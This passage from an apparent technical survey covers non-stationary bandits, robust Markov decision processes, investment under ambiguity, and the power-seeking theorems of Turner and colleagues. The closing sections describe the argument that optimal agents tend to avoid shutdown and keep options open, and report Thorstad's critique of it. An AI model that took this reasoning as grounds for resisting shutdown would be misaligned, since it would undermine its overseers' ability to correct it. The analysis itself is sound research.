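The loss per play is therefore about (KV/T)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. With two machines and a budget of 3, that is 0.1 for a game of 6,000 plays and 0.05 for one of 48,000. If the budget stays fixed, the loss per play approaches zero as the game gets longer. But if the budget grows in proportion to the number of plays, no strategy can make the loss per play approach zero.

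Many small changes in the payoffs can lose a player more than a few large ones. If the payoffs change only a few times, the loss over T plays grows as √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the same total change can arrive in many steps that are each too small to notice in time, the loss grows as T^(2/3). Over a million plays, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

Besbes and colleagues come close to the best possible regret rate by restarting an ordinary learning method from scratch at regular intervals. In simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T to the power 0.70, compared with a theoretical exponent of 0.67. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that versions of UCB with periodic resets, a sliding window or discounted payoffs all achieve the best order of regret.

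To choose the right window or interval, the gambler needs to know roughly how much change to expect. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) accounts for how noisy the payoffs are and derives the lowest worst-case regret for every budget that the gambler knows in advance. It leaves open the general case in which the budget is unknown and the payoffs have little noise.

### Does change call for more exploration?

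Besbes and colleagues say that changing payoffs encourage exploration because old information is less useful. Posen and Levinthal (2012) argue in *Chasing a Moving Target* that change also shortens the useful life of anything the gambler learns next, so it can be better to exploit what she already knows.

In one simulation, 25,000 organizations each chose among ten options for 500 periods. Each option succeeded or failed with a probability the organization didn't know. In each period there was some chance of a shock, after which each option had an even chance of getting a new success probability. The organizations differed in how readily they chose options they believed to be inferior. As shocks became more frequent, the best amount of exploration first rose slightly, then fell. When shocks were frequent enough, exploration made little difference because what the organizations learned soon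 became outdated.

Posen and Levinthal also found that organizations switched between options more often in a changing world, even when they kept the same strategy. Shocks made the options they had liked look worse, so their beliefs about different options became more alike. When the chance of a shock was 8% per period, the variance of these beliefs was nearly a third lower than in a stable world. An organization that deliberately explores more may therefore be adding to exploration that has already increased.

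These organizations had a weakness, though, because they averaged all their past results, however old. LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, reran the simulation with a learner that compares the older and newer halves of its record for the option it has just chosen. The more the halves differ, the more likely the learner is to delete the older one. When it does, it also resets its beliefs about options it hasn't tried since the last deletion.

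This learner outperformed the original at every level of change above zero. Over 5,000 periods, the original learner did no better than random choice when shocks were most frequent. LiCalzi and Marchiori found that, with an appropriate way of forgetting, the best amount of exploration falls as shocks become more frequent, without rising first. They conclude that the initial rise isn't an accurate description, but that Posen and Levinthal's main insights still hold.

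Up to a point, more change leads the gambler with the safe machine to try the rejected machine more often. But she waits for better odds each time, so she is less willing to give up present income for information. Whether change increases exploration therefore depends on whether exploration is measured by how often she experiments or by how much income she will give up to do so.

It also matters which machine is changing. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, give an example with two coins that each pay a dollar for heads. One is known to land heads 99% of the time. The other always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal odds, but at each step there is a 99% chance that another such coin replaces it. One toss shows which way the second coin always lands, but this information is almost worthless because the coin will probably be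 replaced before the next toss. A player should therefore always toss the first coin and earn 99 cents per step on average.

Thompson sampling, a popular method, earns at most 75 cents. It draws a plausible value for each coin from its current beliefs and tosses the coin with the higher value. About half the time, the value it draws for the second coin is that of a coin that always lands heads. Keeping those beliefs perfectly up to date doesn't help, because the method doesn't account for how long the information will last.

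Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, which draws a plausible sequence of future payoffs and estimates the current payoff from it. Future tosses of the second coin provide almost no information about its current toss, so its estimated value stays near 50 cents and the method chooses the first coin. Predictive sampling outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment they tested.

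Even durable information is useful only if it could change the player's choice. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bases its regret bound on how fast new uncertainty arises about which machine is best. In one example with k machines, that rate is roughly 1/k of the corresponding quantity in Liu and colleagues' analysis.

### When actions also change the situation

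In a Markov decision process, unlike in a plain bandit problem, an action can also limit later choices. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as its title suggests, studies methods that restart their learning from time to time. It uses separate budgets for changes in rewards and changes in transition probabilities. It divides time into episodes of fixed length and compares the learner with the best policy for each episode.

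*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) studies restless machines whose transition probabilities are unknown and change from one episode to the next. Its method learns a score for each machine's state and uses the scores to choose which machines to play. The method's regret grows roughly as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is now the total change in transition probabilities and T is the number of episodes. Besbes and colleagues found the same powers for slot machines. The paper describes its rate as consistent with established results for changing decision processes.

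Run and Ding cite Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) for analyzing dynamic regret in such processes, and Wei and Luo (2021) for refining the bounds. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Wei and Luo's definition of change to bound the regret of transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Run and Ding think theory has made less progress on determining which parts of a learner's record are still valid. Most of the theory assumes that all the examples come from one coherent task.

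A planner who already has an accurate model of the new rules doesn't need to explore, but she may not have time to work out a new policy. The mixture of old values and fresh search that Pettet and colleagues tested gives each action a score of

α × (its old value) + (1 − α) × (its value in a fresh search),

where α is between 0 and 1. The old value is precise but may be out of date. The fresh one reflects the current rules but is noisy, because it comes from a limited number of simulated futures. This is the same trade-off as the gambler's choice of window.

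For example, suppose that going left was worth 8 and going right 7 under the old rules, while a quick search now gives 5 for left and 6.5 for right. If α, the weight on the old values, is 0.5, left scores 6.5 and right scores 6.75, so the planner goes right. If α is 0.8, left scores 7.4 and right scores 6.9, so she goes left. She should give the old values less weight the more the rules have changed. A more cautious planner would prepare for the worst rules she considers possible.

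### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Many of these guarantees depend on the learner's ability to recover from its experiments. The paper on restless bandits with changing transitions assumes that, in every episode, the learner has a positive probability of visiting every state and trying every action at least once. In models with separate episodes, a bad choice usually does no harm beyond the current episode, because the next one starts afresh.

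When choices cannot be undone, even a simple problem can make a large expected loss unavoidable for any learner. Suppose there are two unmarked doors. One leads to a room that pays 1 per step forever, the other leads to a room that pays nothing, and the learner cannot leave either room. If it chooses the left door with probability q, its expected loss over T steps is qT if the left room pays nothing and (1 − q)T if the left room pays 1. For any q, at least one of these losses is T/2 or more. If the learner could leave the room, it would lose only a step or two.

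Permanent mistakes also change which experiments are worthwhile even when the learner knows the odds. Suppose that each play of the uncertain machine in the first example carries a 1% chance that the casino will ban the gambler from both machines for life. Trying the uncertain machine now is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.25, rather than 0.40 as before. If the chance of a ban is above about 3.5%, she shouldn't try it even if its payoff never changes.

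Permanent mistakes are more dangerous in a changing environment because the learner has to keep experimenting. In a fixed environment, it can test a risky action a few times and then stop, but in a changing one its old results go out of date. The method of Besbes and colleagues makes on the order of T^(2/3) experiments in T plays, or about 10,000 in a million. If each experiment had a 0.1% chance of permanent disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 1 in 22,000.

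Change can also make a recoverable mistake permanent. A courier who takes a ferry to an island to look for customers can normally return the next day. If there is a 1% chance each day that the ferry service will end for good, she has about a 7% chance of being stranded during a week's visit. She can learn little about that risk from her past trips, all of which ended safely, if the ferry company has only just run into trouble.

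Regret may not measure such a loss. If the benchmark starts from the learner's current state, a courier stranded on the island incurs no further regret as long as she makes the best choices available there. To count the loss of the mainland, the benchmark has to include the choices she would still have if she had never taken the ferry.

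## Planning for the worst when transition probabilities are uncertain

The courier couldn't tell from her past trips when the ferry would stop running. A planner who can't put a probability on such a change can list the transition functions she considers possible and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the list. The list is called an uncertainty set, and the model is called a robust Markov decision process.

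Researchers developed this model mainly for planners with too little data. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate.

### A Bellman equation with an opponent

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value V(s) of a state is the most the planner can expect to earn from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

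V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

which adds the reward for the best action to the discounted value of the states it may lead to. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, replaces the known probabilities with a set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

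The planner picks the action a, and an imagined opponent then picks the worst probabilities p. To solve the equation, the planner starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.9 this error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) say in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that this protection requires practically no extra computation. In Iyengar's early tests, however, the robust method took almost twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, though he had not yet optimized his code.

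### Rectangularity

The robust equation gives the right answer if the opponent can choose transition probabilities separately for every state and action, and again at every step. This assumption is called rectangularity, because the uncertainty set is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. It makes the problem solvable because the opponent's current choices don't limit its later ones, so the planner can find the worst case one step at a time. Without such structure, the problem is strongly NP-hard, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

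Iyengar uses an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green to show how the assumption can go wrong. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is one third, whatever the mix of blue and green. Suppose that between 10 and 50 balls are blue. A rectangular opponent can assume 10 blue balls at the announcement, which gives a 40/90 chance that the ball isn't green, and 50 at the next step, which gives a 30/80 chance that a ball that isn't green is red. Multiplying these gives a one-sixth chance of red, half the true chance, although no single urn can hold both 10 and 50 blue balls.

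### Two routes and a sure payoff

In a constructed example, a planner can take a sure payoff of 0.7 or keep two routes open, only one of which she can try. Each route gives a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, which happens with probability 0.9 at best and 0.6 at worst.

| Routes the opponent can worsen | How the planner picks a route | Value of the open choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Any way she likes | 0.6 | Sure payoff |
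| One | By a rule the opponent can predict | 0.6 | Sure payoff |
| One | By coin toss, after the opponent has chosen | 0.75 | Open choice |
| One | After seeing which route is worse | 0.9 | Open choice |

Under rectangularity, the opponent can worsen both routes, so having two is no better than having one. If the opponent can worsen only one, a planner who chooses between them by coin toss gets an expected value of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.75.

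Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) allow such limits. In their model the opponent still chooses separately for each state, but the uncertainty set can link the actions available in that state. Such sets are called s-rectangular, and Iyengar's version sa-rectangular. According to *Partial Policy Iteration for Robust MDPs*, s-rectangular sets often lead to less cautious policies but are harder to compute with, because the best policy may have to randomize, as it does here. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) continues the work on faster methods.

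More routes help only if the opponent can't worsen them all. With n routes of which it can worsen k, a planner who picks at random gets

0.9 − 0.3 × k/n.

If the opponent can worsen one of the ten routes, the open choice is worth 0.87. If the opponent can worsen all ten, it is worth 0.6. The open choice beats the sure payoff only if the opponent can worsen fewer than two thirds of the routes.

The planner does better if she can try the second route after the first fails. Even if each route succeeds with probability only 0.6, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, as long as they fail independently. If they always fail together, because the same storm closes both, the probability drops back to 0.6.

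### An opponent who picks once

Suppose the planner makes the trip every day. The opponent may either pick one route to worsen permanently or pick again each morning. Iyengar proves that, in his rectangular model, the opponent's extra freedom in the second case makes no difference to a planner who always follows the same rule and ignores her past results, because the opponent's best reply to a fixed rule is also fixed.

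It can make a large difference to a planner who remembers. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two actions, one leading to a state that pays 1 and the other to a state that pays nothing. Either way, the planner then returns to the start and chooses again. The opponent decides at the outset which action is the good one. If she tosses a coin every time, she earns

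½ × γ/(1 − γ²).

If she tosses a coin only the first time, then repeats the action if it paid and switches if it didn't, she earns

γ × [½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)].

With γ = 0.9, these values are about 2.37 and 4.29, and a planner who knew the good action from the start would earn 4.74. If the opponent could swap the actions before every choice, she could not use the first result to predict the next, and she could guarantee only 2.37.

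Learning takes longer on the two routes, because a good route sometimes fails and a bad one often succeeds. After 20 trips on each, she can expect about 18 successes on one and 12 on the other, which is usually enough to tell which is better. She can then earn about 0.9 a day if the opponent chose once, but only 0.75 if it chooses again each morning. Keeping both routes open is therefore worth more when the unknown rules are fixed than when they change.

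Which opponent is more realistic depends on how soon the planner returns to the same choice. Iyengar compares road traffic with data networks. By the time a driver returns to a junction, the delays may well have changed, so it is reasonable to let the opponent choose again. A data network operates much faster, and its delays may hardly change between visits.

### Worst-case value and minimax regret

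Planning for the worst case ignores the gains a cautious choice might miss. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that most robust methods maximize the worst-case value, and uses regret instead. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan for the true probabilities, whatever those turn out to be. Under minimax regret, the planner picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

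Minimax regret and the worst-case rule can give different answers about whether to keep options open. Suppose again that the opponent can worsen either route or both. If a route turns out to succeed with probability 0.9, the sure payoff falls short of it by 0.2. A coin toss between the routes falls short of the best choice by at most 0.15, when one route is good and the other bad. If both are bad, the coin toss yields 0.1 less than the sure payoff. Minimax regret therefore favors the open choice, whereas the worst-case rule favors the sure payoff.

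When options are ranked by regret, however, adding one can change the ranking of two others even if the planner would never choose the new one. Suppose there is also a boat that succeeds with probability 0.95 when both routes are at their worst, and never otherwise. The coin toss may now fall short of the best option by as much as 0.35 and the sure payoff by only 0.25, so their order reverses. The planner would still not choose the boat, because it could fall short by 0.9.

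### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) argues that rectangular sets are too cautious when common factors influence many transitions at once. For example, a traveler must cross two bridges, and each crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, or 0.6 if the opponent worsens it. A rectangular set lets the opponent worsen both crossings, so the journey succeeds with probability 0.36. If only one bridge can be in bad repair, the probability is 0.54. If a successful journey pays 1, a traveler who plans for the worst case would accept a sure payoff of 0.5 instead of traveling in the first case but not in the second.

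One reply is that the planner can choose how cautious to be. Wiesemann and colleagues build the uncertainty set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a confidence chosen in advance. Their policy then achieves at least its worst-case value with that confidence. This guarantee depends on the quality of the data, and a set built from old observations may not contain the new probabilities if the environment has changed since.

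A robust policy may also give up less reward than one would expect. In three simulation runs, Iyengar compared an ordinary policy with one robust at a 95% confidence level. The robust policy's reward was about 15% lower if the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than two and a half times as high in the worst case. He calls the results preliminary and suggests that they arose because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

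Other researchers have looked for less restrictive sets. Grand-Clément covers several, including "lightning does not strike twice" models, which limit how often the opponent can strike. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* instead limits the total distance between the true probabilities and the estimates. If the squares of the reductions in the two bridges' probabilities can sum to at most 0.3², the opponent does the most harm by lowering each probability by about 0.21. The journey then succeeds with probability 0.47, between the other two figures.

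These limits make planning harder. The worst case at the second bridge now depends on what the opponent did at the first, so the usual step-by-step equation no longer works. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) identifies some exceptions. In r-rectangular sets, a few common factors determine all the transitions, much as the weather affects every road in a region. The planner can find the best policy for such a set by solving an sa-rectangular problem over a larger set, so modeling the common factors doesn't make the problem intractable.

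### Investing when the odds are unknown

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, where they aren't. The copper company faced only risk, because it knew the trend and volatility of its mine's value. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (a 2002 working paper, published in 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki study a firm that doesn't know the probabilities and plans for the worst. They find that more risk raises the value of an investment opportunity and more ambiguity lowers it, but both make the firm more likely to wait.

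Their two-period model shows why. In a version with invented figures and no discounting, a firm owns a patent and needs a factory that costs 100. If it builds now, it earns 35 this period and an average of 100 next period, which leaves an average of 35 after paying for the factory. If it waits, it builds only in a boom.

| Profit next period | Chance of a boom | Build now | Wait | Value of the patent |
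|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 or 40 | 0.5 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| 180 or 20 | 0.5 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| 160 or 40 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 23 | 24 | 24 |

In the second row, the wider spread makes waiting more valuable, as higher volatility did for the copper company. In the third row, the firm assumes the chance of a boom is only 0.4. This lowers the value of building now by 12, but the value of waiting by only 6, because a firm that waits avoids the low profit.

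Ambiguity can either delay investment or speed it up. Miao and Wang (2011) show in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* that the effect depends on whether the firm is more unsure about what happens while it waits or about what it gets when it acts. If acting ends the uncertainty, ambiguity leads the firm to act sooner.

Their 2004 working paper gives an example in which a project costs 145 and is worth 100 now. Its value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods, and the discount factor is 0.2. After one rise, the project is worth 150, so investing gains 5. A second rise would increase the gain to 80. If the chance of that rise is one half, waiting is worth 0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8, so it is better to wait. If the chance may be as low as one quarter, a cautious investor values waiting at only 4 and invests immediately.

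Planning for the worst can make the company open the copper mine earlier or later, depending on whether it can sell the finished mine. Suppose the company knows only that the trend in the mine's value lies between −2% and +2% a year, with volatility and the interest rate at 20% and 4% as before. If it can sell the finished mine immediately at the market price, it plans for a trend of −2% while it waits, and opens the mine at a value of 158 million instead of 200 million. If it has to run the mine itself, it also plans for a −2% trend in profits after opening. It then values the mine at about 17 times its yearly profit instead of 25, and opens it only once profits reach 9.5 million a year instead of 8 million. The danger of a copper substitute likewise raised the profit the company required.

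Miao and Wang apply the same reasoning to firms that are losing money. A firm that is unsure whether its market will recover leaves sooner, while one that is unsure what it could earn elsewhere stays longer. They suggest that ambiguity about demand might explain why many information technology firms closed quickly in the downturn of the early 2000s, but they don't test this. In the extreme case, where the firm treats every probability distribution as possible, waiting has no option value. The firm then follows the net present value rule, using the worst possible profits instead of the average ones.

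## Power-seeking theorems with fixed dynamics, and change as discounting

A planner who prepares for the worst transition function knows her goal but not the environment's dynamics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues study the reverse case, where the dynamics are fixed and the goal could be almost anything. They wrote it with artificial intelligence in mind. An AI system loses nearly all its later choices when it is switched off, so if keeping choices open helps achieve most goals, avoiding shutdown does too. But the mathematics applies to any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

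In a constructed example, an agent stands at the entrance of a maze. Left leads straight to a room it can never leave. Right leads through a corridor, where it can't stop, to one of three other rooms it can never leave. The maze has six states: the entrance, the left room, the corridor and the three right-hand rooms.

### Visit distributions and POWER

If rewards depend only on the state, a policy's value depends only on how often and how soon the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its visit distribution, which adds up the discounted visits to each state. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes left makes 1 discounted visit to the entrance and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 to the left room. An agent that goes right makes 1 to the entrance, 0.9 to the corridor and 8.1 to its chosen room.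 The entrance has four visit distributions, one for each final room, and these are the agent's options.

In symbols, the visit distribution is

e + γTe + γ²T²e + …,

where e marks the starting state and T is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. This formula assumes that the rules never change, because T² applies the same table twice. If they did change, the third term would be γ²T₂T₁e, and the agent's options would depend on when it set out.

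The POWER of a state measures how well an agent there could do on average over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function and V* is the value of the best policy for it. The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

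Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). The left room therefore has a POWER of ½, and the corridor, which offers a choice of three rooms, has a POWER of ¾. With γ = 0.99, the entrance has a POWER of about 0.80, so the agent loses much more POWER by going left than by going right.

An early version of the paper relates POWER to reversibility. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.01. An agent that values the future highly can therefore lose a lot of POWER in one step only if it can't return in the next step.

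### Counting permutations

POWER depends on how likely each reward function is, and nobody knows the right probabilities. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing them by taking one reward function at a time and shuffling its rewards among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions the orbit of the original.

For example, a reward function might give 1 in one state of the maze and 0 in the other five. It has six permutations, one for each state that could hold the reward. Going right is best in the four that put the reward in the corridor or a right-hand room, and going left is best in one. If the reward is at the entrance, the direction makes no difference.

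Right is at least as good as left for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations strictly favor right as strictly favor left. The definition also covers orbits of probability distributions over reward functions. It allows ties. For example, if every state but one gives a reward of 1, each direction is strictly better in one permutation and they are equally good in the other four.

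### The two main theorems

Proposition 6.9 in the paper holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1. It applies to two actions, a and b, when swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after b into one available after a. If no other action leads to the states that follow a and b, a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions. If the agent also can't return to its starting state after choosing b, a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most reward functions.

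The maze doesn't meet this condition. The agent can reach the left room one step sooner than any right-hand room, and swapping states can't change that. If the left room also had a corridor leading to it, swapping the two corridors with each other, and the left room with one of the right-hand rooms, would produce the copy. Proposition 6.9 would then favor going right at any discount factor.

Theorem 6.13 has a looser condition but applies only to an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. The time it takes to reach a room doesn't affect this average. The theorem compares long-run patterns of visits, such as staying in one room forever or going around a loop. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be best, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely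 to end up in the larger set. The maze meets this condition because right leads to three permanent rooms and left leads to one.

Theorem 6.13 depends even more on fixed dynamics than Proposition 6.9 does, because a policy may never settle into a long-run pattern if the dynamics keep changing. The theorem describes only where agents tend to end up, but at a fork like the one in the maze, where the two directions lead to separate rooms, that also determines which way they go.

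Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which programmers often represent as a state that the agent can't leave. Unless shutdown is the only such state, an agent that maximizes average reward tends to end up elsewhere. In the early version of their paper, they calculate that in a small textbook maze with 11 places to stay, a sufficiently farsighted agent avoids any given place under 10/11 of reward functions. This holds for any continuous distribution of rewards, as long as each state's reward is drawn independently from that same distribution.

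### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a POWER of ¾ and going northeast to ⅔, yet northeast is optimal with probability ⅔ and north with probability ⅓.

These figures come from the following layout when rewards are uniform and γ is close to 1. North leads to a place where the agent can stay or move on to a junction. Northeast leads directly to the junction, which has two other places to stay beyond it. An agent that goes north can still reach all three places, so it has more POWER. But the best place is beyond the junction two times out of three, and in those cases going north first only delays the agent. POWER averages how much an agent could gain, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on how often each action is best.

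### Change as discounting

In the maze, let L be the reward of the left room, C that of the corridor and M the highest reward among the right-hand rooms. Right is better if

(1 − γ)C + γM > L.

The left-hand side is always between 0 and 1. Since L is uniform, the probability that it is smaller equals the average of that side, which is

(1 − γ) × ½ + γ × ¾ = ½ + γ/4.

Right is therefore optimal with probability 0.748 if γ = 0.99.

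Now suppose that each step brings, with probability h, a change after which the agent's position no longer matters. The maze might collapse, for example, or someone might move the agent to the same new place wherever it was. Let W be the value of whatever follows. If s′ is the next state, the value of a policy is then

V(s) = R(s) + γ[(1 − h)V(s′) + hW].

The term γhW is the same in every state and under every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and a discount factor of γ(1 − h). The risk of losing an unused mining right raised the copper company's discount rate in the same way.

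With γ = 0.99 and a hazard rate of 5%, the new discount factor is 0.9405. The agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), shrinks from 100 steps to about 17. Yet the probability that going right is optimal falls only from 0.748 to 0.735, because the corridor to the three rooms takes just one step. If it took k steps, the probability would be ½ + γᵏ/4, and the hazard would matter much more.

| Length of the corridor | No change (γ = 0.99) | Hazard rate of 5% (γ = 0.9405) |
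|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| 10 steps | 0.726 | 0.635 |
| 50 steps | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| 100 steps | 0.592 | 0.501 |

These results hold only if the agent's actions don't affect the hazard rate. They also fail if the agent's position still matters after the change, as when a flood fills only some of the rooms.

Proposition 6.9 still applies under this kind of change, because it holds for every discount factor. If left had its own corridor, no hazard rate could make a majority of permutations favor left over right. Theorem 6.13 does not give this guarantee, because even a small hazard keeps the discount factor below 1.

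In the original maze, a hazard of change can reverse a majority that holds in the long run. Suppose a reward function gives −1,000, −90 and −8 in three of the six states and 0 in the others, which allows 120 permutations. With γ = 0.99, right is strictly better in 56 of them and left in 46. A hazard rate of 10% lowers γ to 0.891, and left is then better in 54 and right in 48. The other 18 are ties in both cases. The hazard gives the corridor more weight and the rooms beyond it less, so a large penalty in the corridor is more often a reason to go left. This reward function is unusual, and right is still more likely to be optimal when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution.

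### When the hazard rate is unknown

An agent may not know how likely change is. Suppose the hazard rate is either 1% or 20% per step, with equal odds. The average is 10.5%, and that is the right figure for the first step. Over 50 steps, however, the chance of no change is

½ × 0.99⁵⁰ + ½ × 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.303.

A constant hazard rate of about 2.4% would give the same result. At 10.5%, the chance of getting through 50 steps would be about 0.4%.

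This is because a world with a 20% hazard rate rarely goes 50 steps without changing, so if nothing has changed by then, the world is almost certainly the safer one. After ten steps without a change, the probability that the hazard rate is 20% has already fallen from 50% to about 11%, and the expected hazard for the next step is 3%. After 20 such steps, the expected hazard is about 1.3%.

An agent that uses the average hazard rate therefore undervalues distant options. With a 50-step corridor and γ = 0.99, going right is optimal with probability 0.585 if the agent accounts for both possible hazard rates. If it used the average of 10.5% at every step, it would calculate 0.501 and treat the rooms beyond the corridor as almost worthless.

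No single discount factor can represent uncertainty about the hazard rate, because the expected hazard falls as time passes without a change. The agent has to include in its state either the number of steps without a change or its belief about the hazard rate. If the hazard rate may rise, a long period without a change is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Short horizons as protection against errors

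A planner may also have reason to use a lower discount factor when nothing is about to change but her model is inaccurate. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a shorter planning horizon can only make plans worse when the model is exact, but can lead to a better policy than the true horizon would when the model is estimated from data.

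Jiang and colleagues explain this as protection against overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A longer horizon allows a larger variety of policies, so errors in the model can lead the planner to a bad choice in more ways. When γ = 0, the planner takes the highest immediate reward, and errors in the transition probabilities cannot affect the choice. Jiang and colleagues prove that the variety of policies grows with the horizon, and use this to bound how much a planner can lose.

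This differs from the discounting that comes from a hazard. In the maze, 0.9405 is the correct discount factor even for an agent with a perfect model, because later rewards are less likely to arrive. Jiang and colleagues' planner still cares about distant rewards as much as before, but she ignores some of them because she can't predict them well. As she collects more data, she should look further ahead. A drifting environment can give her both reasons to discount, because it can make later rewards less likely to arrive and also makes her old data less accurate.

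The loss from a short planning horizon depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) considers planners with accurate models and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. In the maze, a planner who looks only one step ahead compares the left room with the corridor and never considers the rooms beyond.

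### How the best action shifts with the discount factor

With uniform rewards, the 5% hazard rate changes the best direction for only about 1.7% of reward functions. About 1.5% switch from right to left and 0.2% from left to right, so the share for which right is best falls slightly, from 0.748 to 0.735. One reward function that switches to left gives 0.77 in the left room, 0 in the corridor and at most 0.8 in the right-hand rooms. Going right is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 per step without the hazard, more than left's 0.77, but only 0.752 with it.

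Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, identifies exactly when such a shift is possible in a deterministic environment. It is possible if one of the agent's next states leads to a state the agent can't reach in one step from either its present state or the alternative next state. The corridor meets this condition, and Turner suggests that the vast majority of deterministic environments do.

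He also proves a limit on how often the best action can change as γ goes from 0 to 1. In an environment with n states, which of two policies is better can change at most 2n − 1 times, unless they are always equally good. Adding this up over all pairs of options in the maze gives a limit of 99 different sets of best policies. That limit is very loose, since the choice between left and right can change only once. The changes stop once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the reward function.

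The distribution of rewards can also affect which action is more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner's examples, two actions are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniformly distributed. Under one distribution that makes high rewards more common than low ones, one of the actions is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is about 0.54 when γ = ½. The layout of an environment therefore doesn't always determine which action suits more goals, even when no state is special in advance.

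### Does the count depend on how one draws the maze?

The theorems count states, so their conclusions can depend on whether a situation is modeled as one state or many. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses this to challenge the argument that AI systems will tend to resist shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it.

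The maze works the same way. If the left room has nine tiles and each tile is a separate state, the agent has nine states it can stay in if it goes left and three if it goes right. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the probability that right is optimal falls from ¾ to ¼, although the maze's layout is unchanged.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the agent would prefer Dreamland, designers could solve the shutdown problem by offering it a Dreamland. If instead a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, and was equally poor when shutdown was a single state.

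The best reply is that states should count separately only if some plausible goal rewards them differently. If every plausible goal gives all nine tiles the same reward, they should share one reward in the calculation, and the probability returns to ¾. If some plausible goals reward the tiles differently, the left room offers more options, and the theorem's result favoring it is correct. So the count isn't arbitrary, but it depends on an assumption about goals that the theorems can't provide.

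Thorstad also objects that permutations are weak evidence of how an actual agent behaves. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his possible actions greatly increases the number of permutations in which a crime is best, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit one. The same might be true of a capable AI system trained on reasonably good data. Even a strong tendency to seek POWER needn't be harmful in itself, because POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and those could be good goals, such as saving the whales.

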